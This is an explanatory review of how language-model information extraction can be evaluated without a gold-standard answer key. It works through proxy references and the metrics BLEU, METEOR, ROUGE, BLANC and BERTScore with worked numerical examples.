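# Evaluating Language-Model Extraction Without a Gold-Standard Reference

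## Extraction tasks and the missing answer key

Information extraction means finding particular items in a text, such as the parties to a contract, the dose in a drug trial, or the grades on a school transcript, and returning them in a usable form. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do this from a plain instruction. Evaluators normally compare the output with an answer key, but many documents don't have one. Researchers then use substitute keys and scores designed for translations and summaries. It is unclear what those scores measure when they are applied to extraction.

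Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen (2023), in *Mapping the Challenges of HCI*, set out to list the open research problems in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to extract 34,638 candidate "research challenges" from all 879 papers at the field's main conference in 2023. They then used the stronger GPT-4 to cut each paper's list to the five most important, which left 4,392. No benchmark existed for the task, and nobody had read the 879 papers and written down what the models should have found.

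### What makes a task extraction

In an extraction task, a model must return the items in a text that fit a request. The items may be phrases, field values or relations (links between two items, such as a drug and the illness it treats).

Translation also starts from a text, but the translator has to carry over all of it, so good translations of a passage share their content and differ mainly in wording. A summary writer chooses both what to keep and how to word it. In *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, a survey of how language models grade generated text, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that a news summary should capture the key information, stay faithful to the article and read well, and that many different summaries can do this.

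The number of acceptable outputs in an extraction task depends on the item. A passport number has one correct form, and a list of ingredients has one correct set of members, in any order. A research challenge can be worded in many ways, and two careful readers may disagree about whether a given sentence contains one at all. *Learning to structure data from user-generated thematic corpora* (2026) covers all three kinds of item and uses a different comparison for each, all of which require an answer key: identical strings for exact values, a count of shared members for lists, and a language model's similarity score from 0 to 10 for free text.

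### Why the key is missing

A *gold-standard reference* is an answer that qualified people have written or approved and that an evaluator uses to score outputs. Such references are expensive. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, add that many tasks need several references per text, because the same information can be worded equally well in many ways.

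Expert time is the most obvious obstacle to building an answer key. *TextMineX* (2025) concerns humanitarian mine action, a field with few annotated documents, where the work of labelling a test set by hand limits how much can be evaluated. Even a small key can depend on one person. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), a single expert annotated 52 papers from a written codebook, and every paper was checked a second time. The study still warns of fatigue and of personal choices about how to standardise values that disciplines report differently. Its absolute scores therefore need some caution, but its comparisons between models are less affected because every model was scored against the same key.

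Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen tried to get human answers for part of their corpus. A postdoctoral researcher with six years' experience in HCI read 45 of the papers and set out to list the five most important challenges in each. In unfamiliar areas the annotator tended to copy sentences verbatim, and as the work went on sometimes just scanned the headlines. Cutting each list to five was so demanding that the pair dropped the limit and accepted lists of 4 to 21 items. More time would have helped with the fatigue, but it would not have settled how many challenges a paper contains, which depends partly on what the reader counts as a challenge. GPT-3.5 returned as few as 3 for one paper and as many as 198 for another.

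New documents are often the fairest test, but they have no answer key because nobody has had time to make one. The 2023 papers were published after both models were trained, so neither model could have memorised them. Answer keys for private documents, such as a hospital's records or a firm's contracts, are also hard to make because few qualified outsiders are allowed to read them.

Even when an answer key exists, it can be too narrow. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026), a paper on product descriptions, gives the example of a key that lists "Fiji" where a model returns "Fiji Natural Artesian Water". String comparison marks the model wrong, although the source text supports the longer answer. Annotators of large product datasets may record only one value for each attribute and leave out valid alternatives in the text.

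Where no gold-standard reference exists, evaluators often substitute a *proxy reference*, also called a pseudo-reference, which is text taken from the source document or written by another model. For each extracted challenge, Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen used the most similar sentence in the source paper as the proxy. Translation evaluation has long had many references, but it too has begun to do without new human-written ones. WMT (2026), the annual Conference on Machine Translation, planned references for only some language pairs in its 2026 evaluation task. These were to be machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed.

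### Four properties that one score can blur

Suppose that a document consists of these four sentences, invented for the purpose:

> We gave forty older adults a watch that detects falls. They charged it every night. Nobody yet knows how to detect a fall in the shower. It is also unclear how to alert neighbours without revealing where the wearer lives.

The request is to list the unsolved problems. There are two, in the third and fourth sentences. Four models return the following.

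| Output | Faithful? | Right kind of item? | Complete? | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Nobody yet knows how to detect a fall in the shower." | Yes | Yes | One of two | Identical to a source sentence |
| B. "They charged it every night." | Yes | No | None of two | Identical to a source sentence |
| C. "Spotting tumbles while someone is showering; warning people next door but keeping the wearer's address private." | Yes | Yes | Both | Distant |
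| D. "Nobody yet knows how to detect a fall on the stairs." | No | Yes | None of two | Nearly identical |

*Faithfulness* is whether the source text supports the output. D fails because the document contains nothing about stairs. *Task validity* is whether the output is the kind of thing requested. B fails because its sentence, though true and copied verbatim, answers a different question. *Completeness* is whether the output includes everything it should, and only C does. *Closeness of wording* is the extent to which the output shares words and phrases with another text, in this case the source.

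A score based only on closeness of wording would tie A and B for first place and rank D above C, even though D is invented and C is the only complete answer. A score based only on faithfulness would improve the ranking of D but not of B.

Evaluators of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and then answers from them, make much the same distinctions. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) list faithfulness, answer relevance (roughly, task validity) and completeness among the criteria for such systems, and argue that similarity to a reference text cannot account for them.

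### Precision, recall and F1

With a gold-standard reference, evaluators of extraction usually count. Say a longer document contains five right items and a model returns four, of which three are right. The three are true positives, the wrong one is a false positive, and the two that the model missed are false negatives. *Precision* is the share of returned items that are right, here 3/4 or 0.75. *Recall* is the share of right items that the model returned, 3/5 or 0.60. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

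$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower figure when the two are far apart. If a model returns only one of five correct items and nothing else, its precision is 1.00 and its recall is 0.20. The ordinary average of those figures is 0.60, but F1 is 0.33.

*ExtractBench* (2026) separates omission, where the answer key has a value but the model leaves the field out, from hallucination, where the key marks a field as empty but the model fills it. Omissions lose true information, while hallucinations can pass false information to whatever uses the output next. Which error is worse depends on how the output is used, but F1 weighs precision and recall equally.

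All these counts depend on the rule for what is "right". *Exact matching* accepts only identical strings, while *soft matching* also accepts strings that are similar enough under a stated rule. The counts also depend on the unit of comparison. *Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026), which concerns course records, standardizes capitalization and removes stray spaces, then compares each whole row (academic field, course name, grade and credits) as one item. Under that rule, a single wrong grade makes the returned row a false positive and the true row a false negative, even though the other three values are correct.

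### How researchers test a metric

A count of the passport numbers in a text can be right or wrong, but a score such as BLEU, which counts the runs of words that an output shares with a reference, has to be justified by its agreement with human judgment. In a validation study, researchers have people rate a set of outputs, compute the metric on the same outputs, and measure the correlation between the two. Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, compares this to the use of stand-in measures in medicine, where a doctor may judge an AIDS drug by the amount of virus in the blood if earlier trials have linked that amount to patients' health.

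There are two common ways to compute the correlation. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) sets them out for *m* systems that each produce an output for *n* texts, with human scores *X* and metric scores *Y*:

$$r_{\text{output}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(X_i, Y_i) \qquad\qquad r_{\text{system}} = C(\bar{X}, \bar{Y})$$

*C* is any standard correlation coefficient. The formula on the left correlates the two sets of scores for the *m* outputs of each text, then averages the results over all texts. The formula on the right averages each system's scores over all texts, then correlates the averages. A metric can do badly by the first formula and well by the second if it scores many individual outputs wrongly but its errors fall evenly on all systems. The errors then cancel out in the averages, and the systems are still ranked in the right order.

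WMT's yearly tests show how much an automatic grader's rank can differ between comparing translation systems and scoring single passages. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of these graders with human ratings. GPT-4.1, prompted to act as a *judge model* (a language model that grades a model's output), tied for first at telling better translation systems from worse ones but ranked 18th on single passages. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, ranked 6th on systems and 3rd on passages. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces the next year's results, in which the judge model Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 on single passages and BERTScore scored 0.496. The texts, languages and statistic all changed between the two years, so it is hard to say which change reversed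 the order.

The human scores used in the correlation are inconsistent too. *Hy-MT3* also reports a test in which ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged nearly 16 points.

In Reiter's review, the correlation between BLEU and human judgment varied widely with the setting. The review covers 284 correlations from 34 papers, and classes 0.85 or more as high and 0.70 to 0.85 as medium. Most correlations were medium or high for whole translation systems, but they were poor for single translations and for text generation other than translation. Even for German-to-English news translation at the same conference, the correlation ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013.

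Moving a metric to a new task adds to the uncertainty. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists poor correlation with human judgment among the known results of such transfers. In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), a study of Indian languages, most metrics ranked the systems in the same order as people did on both tasks. ROUGE, a word-overlap score designed for summaries, matched the human ranking for translation (a correlation of 1.00), but its correlation for summarisation was only 0.33. A ranking of just three systems would give these figures if a single pair were swapped, so the gap is less dramatic than it looks. Oliva and colleagues cite firmer evidence from work on computer-generated attack code. There, versions of BLEU and ROUGE failed to track whether the code was correct, while exact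 match and edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one string into the other) came closest to human judgment.

Oliva and colleagues also tabulate the tasks on which the designers of well-known metrics first tested them. Most are translation or summarisation, and none is extraction. There is reason to doubt that the correlations would carry over to extraction, because nearly every output in a translation study is at least an attempt to translate the passage. Raters therefore rarely see anything like output B above, a perfect copy of the wrong sentence, and a metric can correlate highly with their ratings without being tested on the error that matters most in extraction.

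Researchers disagree about how to evaluate extraction without an answer key. Some think proxy references are good enough, at least for comparing systems. Others think similarity scores can describe how an output relates to its source but should not be used to grade it. A third group thinks evaluators should check each extracted item directly against both the source and the request.

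## How BLEU, METEOR, BLANC and BERTScore are computed

Much of the disagreement about similarity scores comes from how they are calculated. BLEU and METEOR were developed for machine translation, BLANC for summarisation, and BERTScore for translation and image captioning. They differ in how they treat word order, synonyms and, above all, length, which matters here because an extracted phrase is usually shorter than the sentence it came from.

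A pair of texts printed by Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen shows how the metrics differ. The GPT models extracted "power dynamics embedded in corporately controlled data" from a paper about personal data. The proxy reference is a 16-word sentence from the same paper. It has nine words about where the paper's approach directs the analysis, followed by the exact seven-word phrase that the models extracted.

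The two researchers used *closest-sentence matching* to find that sentence. A language model turned the output and each source sentence into its own *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text and is close to the embeddings of texts used in similar ways. Software then picked the source sentence whose embedding had the highest *cosine similarity* to that of the output. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and it equals 1 when their directions are the same.

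Since the model copied the phrase from the source, nobody could call it unfaithful. BLEU nevertheless gives it 0.28 out of 1.

### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002 as a cheap substitute for human grading of machine translations. It is a *reference-based metric*, meaning it compares an output with one or more reference texts, which for BLEU are human translations.

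The comparison uses *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, for *n* from one to four. For each length, BLEU takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A cap, known as clipping, stops an output from earning credit by repetition. The output "data data data" would otherwise have a perfect single-word score against any sentence that contains "data" once. With clipping, only one of the three copies counts, and the precision is 1/3. In symbols, for every distinct n-gram *g* in the output:

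$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{output}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{output}}(g)}$$

If there are several references, the cap is the highest count of *g* in any one of them.

BLEU then combines the four precisions by a geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP. With *c* for the number of words in the output and *r* for the number in the reference:

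$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

Output D from the fall-detection example shows the precisions at work. It reads "Nobody yet knows how to detect a fall on the stairs", while the true sentence ends "in the shower". Both have 11 words, so there is no brevity penalty. Nine of D's 11 single words occur in the true sentence, along with seven of its ten two-word runs, six of its nine three-word runs and five of its eight four-word runs:

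$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{9}{11} \cdot \tfrac{7}{10} \cdot \tfrac{6}{9} \cdot \tfrac{5}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.70$$

For the seven-word phrase, every precision is perfect: 7/7, 6/6, 5/5 and 4/4. The brevity penalty does all the damage:

$$\text{BLEU} = e^{\,1 - 16/7} \approx 0.28$$

So an invented statement gets 0.70 and an exact extract gets 0.28.

BLEU's brevity penalty makes sense for translation. Precision alone would give a high score to a translation that consisted of one safe phrase, since every word of it would be right. Recall, here the share of the reference's words that the output covers, would be the natural remedy, but Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, explain that BLEU leaves it out because it is unclear what recall means against several references at once. BLEU uses the brevity penalty instead, on the assumption that a translation much shorter than the reference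 has probably dropped something. This assumption fails for extraction, because an extraction model is supposed to drop most of the text.

#### Single sentences and smoothing

BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its factors is zero. A text with no four-word matches therefore scores zero, which is common when the texts are short. Banerjee and Lavie call sentence-level BLEU potentially meaningless for this reason, and point out that its designers meant it for whole test sets.

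Another pair from the personal-data paper shows the effect. The output is "appropriation and ownership of personal data", and the closest source sentence has 29 words, including the run "of personal data". That sentence contains 3 of the output's 6 single words, 2 of its 5 two-word runs, 1 of its 4 three-word runs and none of its 3 four-word runs. BLEU is therefore exactly 0, although half the words match.

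Smoothing replaces the zero with a small number. One common method adds one to the top and bottom of each fraction for runs of two or more words. The precisions become 3/6, 3/6, 2/5 and 1/4, and their geometric mean is about 0.40. The brevity penalty for 6 words against 29 is about 0.02, so the smoothed score is only 0.009. Other methods add different amounts, and the choice of method matters most for short outputs.

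#### Whole test sets

For a test set, BLEU adds up the matches and lengths over all pairs before dividing, rather than averaging the scores of single sentences. Together, the two pairs from the personal-data paper have matches for 10 of 13 single words, 8 of 11 two-word runs, 6 of 9 three-word runs and 4 of 7 four-word runs. The outputs total 13 words and the references 45. The geometric mean of the precisions is 0.68 and the brevity penalty is 0.085, so BLEU is about 0.06. Averaging the two separate scores, 0.28 and 0, would give 0.14.

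The difference can also go the other way, because outputs that are longer than their references can offset the short ones and remove the brevity penalty for the whole test set. A published BLEU score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says whether it is a corpus score or an average, and which smoothing it uses. The scale also varies, because many tools multiply the result by 100.

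### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR to fix what they saw as BLEU's faults. Besides its lack of recall and its zero scores, they objected that BLEU doesn't establish which word in the output corresponds to which word in the reference, so common words such as "the" can produce accidental matches. They also thought long n-grams were an indirect way to check word order.

METEOR takes the same inputs as BLEU, an output and one or more reference translations, and begins by aligning the words. Each word may link to at most one word in the other text. The default procedure has three stages:

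1. Link words with identical spelling.
2. Among the words left over, link those with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer".
3. Among the words still left over, link synonyms, which METEOR looks up in WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by meaning.

When a stage allows several alignments with the same number of links, METEOR uses the one with the fewest crossings. If the two texts are written one above the other and a line joins each pair of matched words, a crossing is a point where two of these lines intersect.

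The alignment gives a precision *P*, the share of the output's words with a link, and a recall *R*, the share of the reference's words with one. METEOR combines them in a harmonic mean that gives recall nine times the weight of precision:

$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{10\,P R}{R + 9P}$$

A fragmentation penalty then lowers the score for scrambled word order. METEOR groups the matched words into as few "chunks" as possible, where a chunk is a run of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts:

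$$\text{Penalty} = 0.5 \left(\frac{\text{chunks}}{\text{matched words}}\right)^3, \qquad \text{METEOR} = F_{\text{mean}}\,(1 - \text{Penalty})$$

The penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5 when no two matched words are neighbours in both texts. In Banerjee and Lavie's example, the output is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference adds "then" after "president". All six output words match, in two chunks. Precision is 1, recall is 6/7, the weighted mean is 0.870 and the penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³, or about 0.019. The final score is 0.85.

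For the seven-word phrase about power dynamics, precision is 1, recall is 7/16, and there is a single chunk:

$$F_{\text{mean}} = \frac{10 \times 1 \times 0.4375}{0.4375 + 9} \approx 0.464, \qquad \text{Penalty} = 0.5 \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^3 \approx 0.001, \qquad \text{METEOR} \approx 0.46$$

METEOR's stem and synonym matching gives only limited help with free paraphrase. In the fall-detection example, the first half of output C was "Spotting tumbles while someone is showering". None of its words exactly match the source sentence about detecting a fall in the shower. The stem stage links "showering" to "shower", and the synonym stage can link "tumbles" to "fall", giving two matches in separate chunks among 6 output words and 11 reference words. The weighted mean is 0.19, and the maximum penalty of 0.5 halves it to a score of about 0.10. Output D scores 0.81, even though it mentions stairs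 that are not in the source.

Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR's design choices on translations from Chinese and Arabic that human judges had rated for adequacy and fluency. When they compared whole systems on the Chinese data, BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was 0.817 and METEOR's was 0.964. Single-word recall alone reached 0.941, so most of the improvement came from counting recall, and the penalty and weighting added little. METEOR's correlation was much lower for single sentences, at 0.331 on the Chinese data and 0.347 on the Arabic.

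Those tests support recall over the words of a reference translation, whereas recall in extraction is the share of a document's research challenges that the model found. When the reference is one source sentence, METEOR's recall measures only how much of that sentence the output reproduced. A model could return one challenge out of twenty, copy its source sentence in full, and have a METEOR recall of 1.

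*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) notes that a later version, METEOR 1.5, gives content words and function words different weights, and that METEOR also uses a table of paraphrases. Because METEOR needs these resources, its full set of features is available for only five languages.

### ROUGE, word error rate and the effect of length

Evaluators often report simpler scores alongside these, including ROUGE, a family of measures that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs, while ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The original measure emphasises recall, but many tools print F1. For the seven-word phrase, ROUGE-1 precision is 1.00, recall is 0.44 and F1 is 0.61, so a score labelled only "ROUGE-1" in a paper could be any of the three.

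Edit distance counts insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters. Turning the seven-word phrase into its source sentence takes 57 insertions, if spaces and the comma count as characters. Word error rate counts the same edits on words and divides by the number of words in the reference. Here nine of the 16 words are missing, so the rate is 0.56. Lower is better for both measures. The exact-match score is 0 because the phrase and the sentence differ.

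The next table shows how the scores change when a model copies only the last few words of the 16-word sentence. Every output is a verbatim extract.

| Words copied | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-1 F1 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

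(METEOR's last entry is really 0.9999, since even a perfect copy counts as one chunk and incurs a tiny penalty.)

The same omission lowers the shortest extract's BLEU score by 95% and its ROUGE-1 score by 60%. If the prompt asks for a short noun phrase, a model that returns one scores worse in every column than a model that returns the whole sentence. Including the first nine words of the source sentence raises BLEU by 0.72, although they add nothing to the research challenge.

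The metrics differ in how they treat extra words. Suppose the two texts swap roles, so that the seven-word phrase is the reference and the whole sentence is the output. BLEU's precisions fall to 7/16, 6/15, 5/14 and 4/13, and with no brevity penalty the score is 0.37. METEOR rises from 0.46 to 0.88, because recall is now perfect and precision has little weight. ROUGE-1 F1 stays at 0.61. Word error rate rises to 9/7, or 1.29, so it isn't a percentage in the usual sense. METEOR therefore penalizes omissions much more than padding, which is reasonable for translation but odd for extraction, where the task is to leave things out.

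### BLANC

The scores so far all need a reference text. In *Fill in the BLANC*, Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020) objected that ROUGE compares a summary with another summary and does not use the document that both are about. They proposed BLANC, a *reference-free metric*, meaning one that uses only the output and its source. BLANC measures how much a summary helps a language model predict missing words in the document.

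The language model is BERT, which Google released in 2018 after training it to fill in words that the trainers had hidden. The main version of the metric, BLANC-help, works as follows:

1. Take a sentence of the document and hide every sixth word, but leave words of fewer than four letters visible, because they are easy to guess anyway.
2. Put the summary in front of the sentence and have BERT guess the hidden words.
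3. Replace the summary with filler, a string of full stops of the same length, and have BERT guess the same words again.
4. Shift the pattern by one word and repeat, until every eligible word has had its turn. Then go on to the next sentence.

The filler keeps the length of BERT's input constant, so that a difference between the two runs must come from the content of the summary. Each hidden word then falls into one of four groups. Suppose that there are ten hidden words in all:

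| | Right with the summary | Wrong with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Right with filler | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong with filler | 4 | 2 |

The summary gained four words and lost one. If *S*₀₁ is the number gained and *S*₁₀ the number lost, then:

$$\text{BLANC} = \frac{S_{01} - S_{10}}{S_{\text{total}}} = \frac{4 - 1}{10} = 0.3$$

The same figure is the difference between BERT's accuracy with the summary, 7/10, and its accuracy with filler, 4/10. In theory BLANC can range from −1 to 1, but Vasilyev and colleagues report that typical values lie between 0, for a useless summary, and 0.3. So a BLANC of 0.3 is a strong result, although a ROUGE or METEOR of 0.3 would look poor.

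A second version, BLANC-tune, briefly trains BERT on copies of the summary with different words hidden, then compares the trained and untrained models on the document. In preliminary experiments, the two versions gave similar values.

To check BLANC against human judgment, Vasilyev and colleagues had ten trained annotators rate 555 machine-generated summaries of news articles on a five-point scale. BLANC agreed with the average rating at least as well as about 30% of the annotators agreed with their colleagues, and ROUGE did about equally well. However, the consensus among annotators was weak. The result fairly supports using BLANC to save the cost of reference summaries, but gives weaker support for trusting any single score.

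BLANC scores also depend on the settings, so scores computed with different settings may not be comparable. *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020) looks at several qualities of a summary separately and recommends parameters that made BLANC about as sensitive as a human annotator to almost all of those qualities.

#### BLANC and copied text

Vasilyev and colleagues warn that when a summary copies a sentence from the document, BERT can fill the gaps in that sentence by copying the hidden words from the summary. They call this help unfair and propose a guard rule that skips any sentence with an exact copy in the summary. They didn't use the rule in most of their own experiments.

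Extraction makes the problem severe. The guard rule would not catch it, because the rule leaves out only exact copies of whole sentences and the phrase about power dynamics is a fragment of its source sentence. That sentence has 16 words, 11 of which have four or more letters, and six of those 11 are in the phrase. If an evaluator treats the sentence as the whole document, the phrase could help BERT correctly predict up to six more of the 11 words. BLANC could then reach 0.55, well above the usual range for a good summary.

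If the evaluator uses the full paper as the document, the same phrase scores close to zero. In a paper with 5,000 eligible words, a gain of six words in one sentence gives a BLANC of about 0.001. The phrase might help BERT predict a few more words elsewhere, but a single research challenge is little help with the methods, participants and results that fill the rest of the paper. A good summary should help more with these because it covers the whole document.

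Oppenlaender and Hämäläinen list BLANC among the scores for their best-matching statements, so their BLANC figures belong with the single-sentence case. They aren't comparable to the 0-to-0.3 range for news summaries, which describes a different quantity.

### BERTScore

N-gram metrics give little or no credit to a correct answer worded differently from the reference. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in conference slides also titled *BERTScore*, use the reference "The weather is cold today". The wrong sentence "The weather is sunny today" shares four of its five words with the reference, while the correct sentence "It is freezing today" shares only two of its four.

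BERTScore compares an output with a reference by matching similar embeddings instead of identical words. A model such as BERT splits both texts into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token an embedding that depends on the sentence around it. For example, "charge" has different embeddings in sentences about batteries and fees. BERTScore then computes the cosine similarity between the embedding of every token in the output and that of every token in the reference.

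For the weather example, this gives a grid of 20 similarities. The table below shows only the best match for each word.

| Reference ↓ / Output → | it | is | freezing | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.713 | | | |
| weather | | | 0.515 | |
| is | | 0.858 | | |
| cold | | | 0.796 | |
| today | | | | 0.913 |

Recall averages the best match for each of the five reference words, which is the highest value in each row:

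$$R = \frac{0.713 + 0.515 + 0.858 + 0.796 + 0.913}{5} = 0.759$$

Precision averages the best match for each of the four output words, the highest value in each column:

$$P = \frac{0.713 + 0.858 + 0.796 + 0.913}{4} = 0.820$$

F1 is 0.788. In general, take a reference of *m* tokens and an output of *n* tokens, and write *s*ᵢⱼ for the cosine similarity between token *i* of the reference and token *j* of the output. Then:

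$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i}\, s_{ij}$$

This matching is "greedy", meaning that each word is paired with its best match, even if that match is already paired with another word. In the table, "freezing" is paired with both "cold" and "weather". METEOR would allow only one of these pairs.

BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight. A token's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so "the" gets a low weight and "freezing" a high one. The weights need a large set of references to be reliable, according to the PyPI page for the designers' *BERTScore* software.

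Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems. On German-to-English translation, its correlation with human ratings of whole systems was 0.999, against 0.971 for BLEU. On Turkish-to-English, the correlation was only 0.499 for BERTScore's F1 and 0.657 for BLEU, though there were just five systems to rank. Giving rare words more weight raised BERTScore's correlation to 0.826. On most of the other language pairs, both metrics were above 0.95, so those results do little to distinguish them.

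#### Why the scores crowd near the top

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore values fall in a small part of that range. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by three of the metric's designers, reports that scores from RoBERTa-large, the default model for English, often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the geometry of the embeddings causes this. The models place even unrelated tokens in roughly the same direction, and greedy matching then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, so a sentence about cooking and a sentence about tax law can score above 0.8.

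The designers' remedy is to measure the score of unrelated text and treat it as zero. They paired random sentences from a large collection of web pages, averaged the BERTScores of the pairs, and used the average as a baseline *b*:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{raw score} - b}{1 - b}$$

The example on PyPI has a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.831 for RoBERTa-large. The designers' note gives another example, an average that drops from 0.9311 to 0.5758, and this implies a slightly higher baseline of 0.838. With a baseline of 0.831, the raw range from 0.85 to 0.95 stretches to a range from 0.11 to 0.70:

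| Raw BERTScore | Rescaled |
|---|---|
| 0.83 | −0.01 |
| 0.85 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rescaling is linear, so it leaves the ranking of systems unchanged. It only makes scores easier to interpret, since readers might otherwise take a raw score of 0.90 for an excellent result. In extraction, unrelated statements from the same research paper will probably still score above zero after rescaling, because they share a subject and a vocabulary, while the baseline comes from random web sentences.

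Computing the BERTScore of the seven-word phrase requires a model, but we can estimate it roughly from the formulas. Each token has an identical partner in the source sentence, but their embeddings differ slightly because the surrounding words differ, so precision should be just under 1. Recall also includes the nine opening words, which have no good partner. If the copied words match at 0.97 and the other nine at 0.85, near the bottom of the usual range, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.94, or 0.62 after rescaling. The nine missing words lower BERTScore too, but the drop looks small because raw scores fall in a narrow range, so the same output can have a BLEU of 0.28 and a BERTScore above 0.9.

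BERTScore also depends on the model used to compute it. The software supports about 130 models, and its PyPI page recommends DeBERTa over the older default because its scores agree better with human ratings. For scientific English, the default is a third model. Each model has its own baseline, so the page recommends that researchers publish the code that identifies their settings. The software also cuts off text after 510 tokens, which rarely affects a sentence but would remove most of a paper.

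Unlike BERTScore, BLEURT learns how to grade outputs. It is a BERT model trained first on millions of artificially altered Wikipedia sentences and then on human ratings of translations, so that it predicts the rating a person would give an output beside its reference. Its scores cannot be worked out by hand from a formula, and they depend on how closely a new task resembles the translations it was trained on.

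### What goes into each score

None of the metrics described here uses the instruction that the model was following. BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEURT compare the output with a reference, and BLANC compares it with the document. The same pair of texts would therefore get the same score whether the instruction asked for research challenges or participants' ages. The instruction can affect the score only if whoever wrote the reference had read the instruction. A proxy reference chosen by similarity to the output removes that influence.

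| Metric | Takes in | Scores well when | Does not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Output and one or more references | The output repeats runs of up to four words and is at least as long as the reference | Meaning in other words; whether a short output is short on purpose |
| METEOR | Output and one or more references, plus a stemmer and a synonym dictionary | The output covers most of the reference's words in the same order | Free paraphrase; most of the harm done by padding |
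| BLANC | Output and source document | The output helps a model guess hidden words throughout the document | The worth of a single item that concerns one sentence |
| BERTScore | Output and reference, plus a language model | Each token has a close partner in the other text | Whether a close partner has the right meaning; unrelated text on a scale that starts at zero, unless rescaled |
| ROUGE | Output and reference | The two texts share words, pairs or an ordered sequence | Synonyms and paraphrase |
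| BLEURT | Output and reference, plus a model trained on ratings | The output resembles those that people rated highly beside their references | Qualities that the training ratings did not cover |
| Word error rate, edit distance | Output and reference | Few changes turn one text into the other | Which changes alter the meaning |
| Exact match | Output and reference | The strings are identical | Any degree of partial correctness |

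## The case for proxy references

The case for proxy references rests on the claims that a comparison text with errors can still rank systems correctly, and that a human reference can be so poor that the source document is a better basis for comparison. Researchers have tested both, mostly on summaries of news articles and more recently on chatbot answers.

### How an imperfect reference can rank systems

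Suppose an evaluator scores several systems on the same documents against proxy references. The score of system *i* on document *j* has three parts:

$$s_{ij} = a\,q_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *q* is the system's true quality, and *a* is how strongly the score responds to quality. The term *b* is a steady advantage or handicap that the proxy gives to one system, for example because that system likes to copy whole sentences. The term *e* covers accidents of single documents. Over many documents the accidents average out, and what remains is *aq + b*. System 1 therefore comes out ahead of system 2 whenever

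$$a\,(q_1 - q_2) > b_2 - b_1$$

Suppose two systems have true qualities of 0.70 and 0.60, and the proxy captures only half of any difference, so *a* is 0.5. The better system then leads by 0.05 on the proxy. A bias of 0.02 toward the weaker system leaves the order correct, but a bias of 0.06 reverses it, and more documents won't correct the error.

A proxy is most likely to treat two systems alike when they are versions of one model that write in the same style, and least likely to when one system copies and the other paraphrases.

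### When the human reference is the weak part

Human references have consistent biases too. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that found that 76.9% of the human-written references in XSum, a widely used set of news summaries, had at least one word with no support in the source article.

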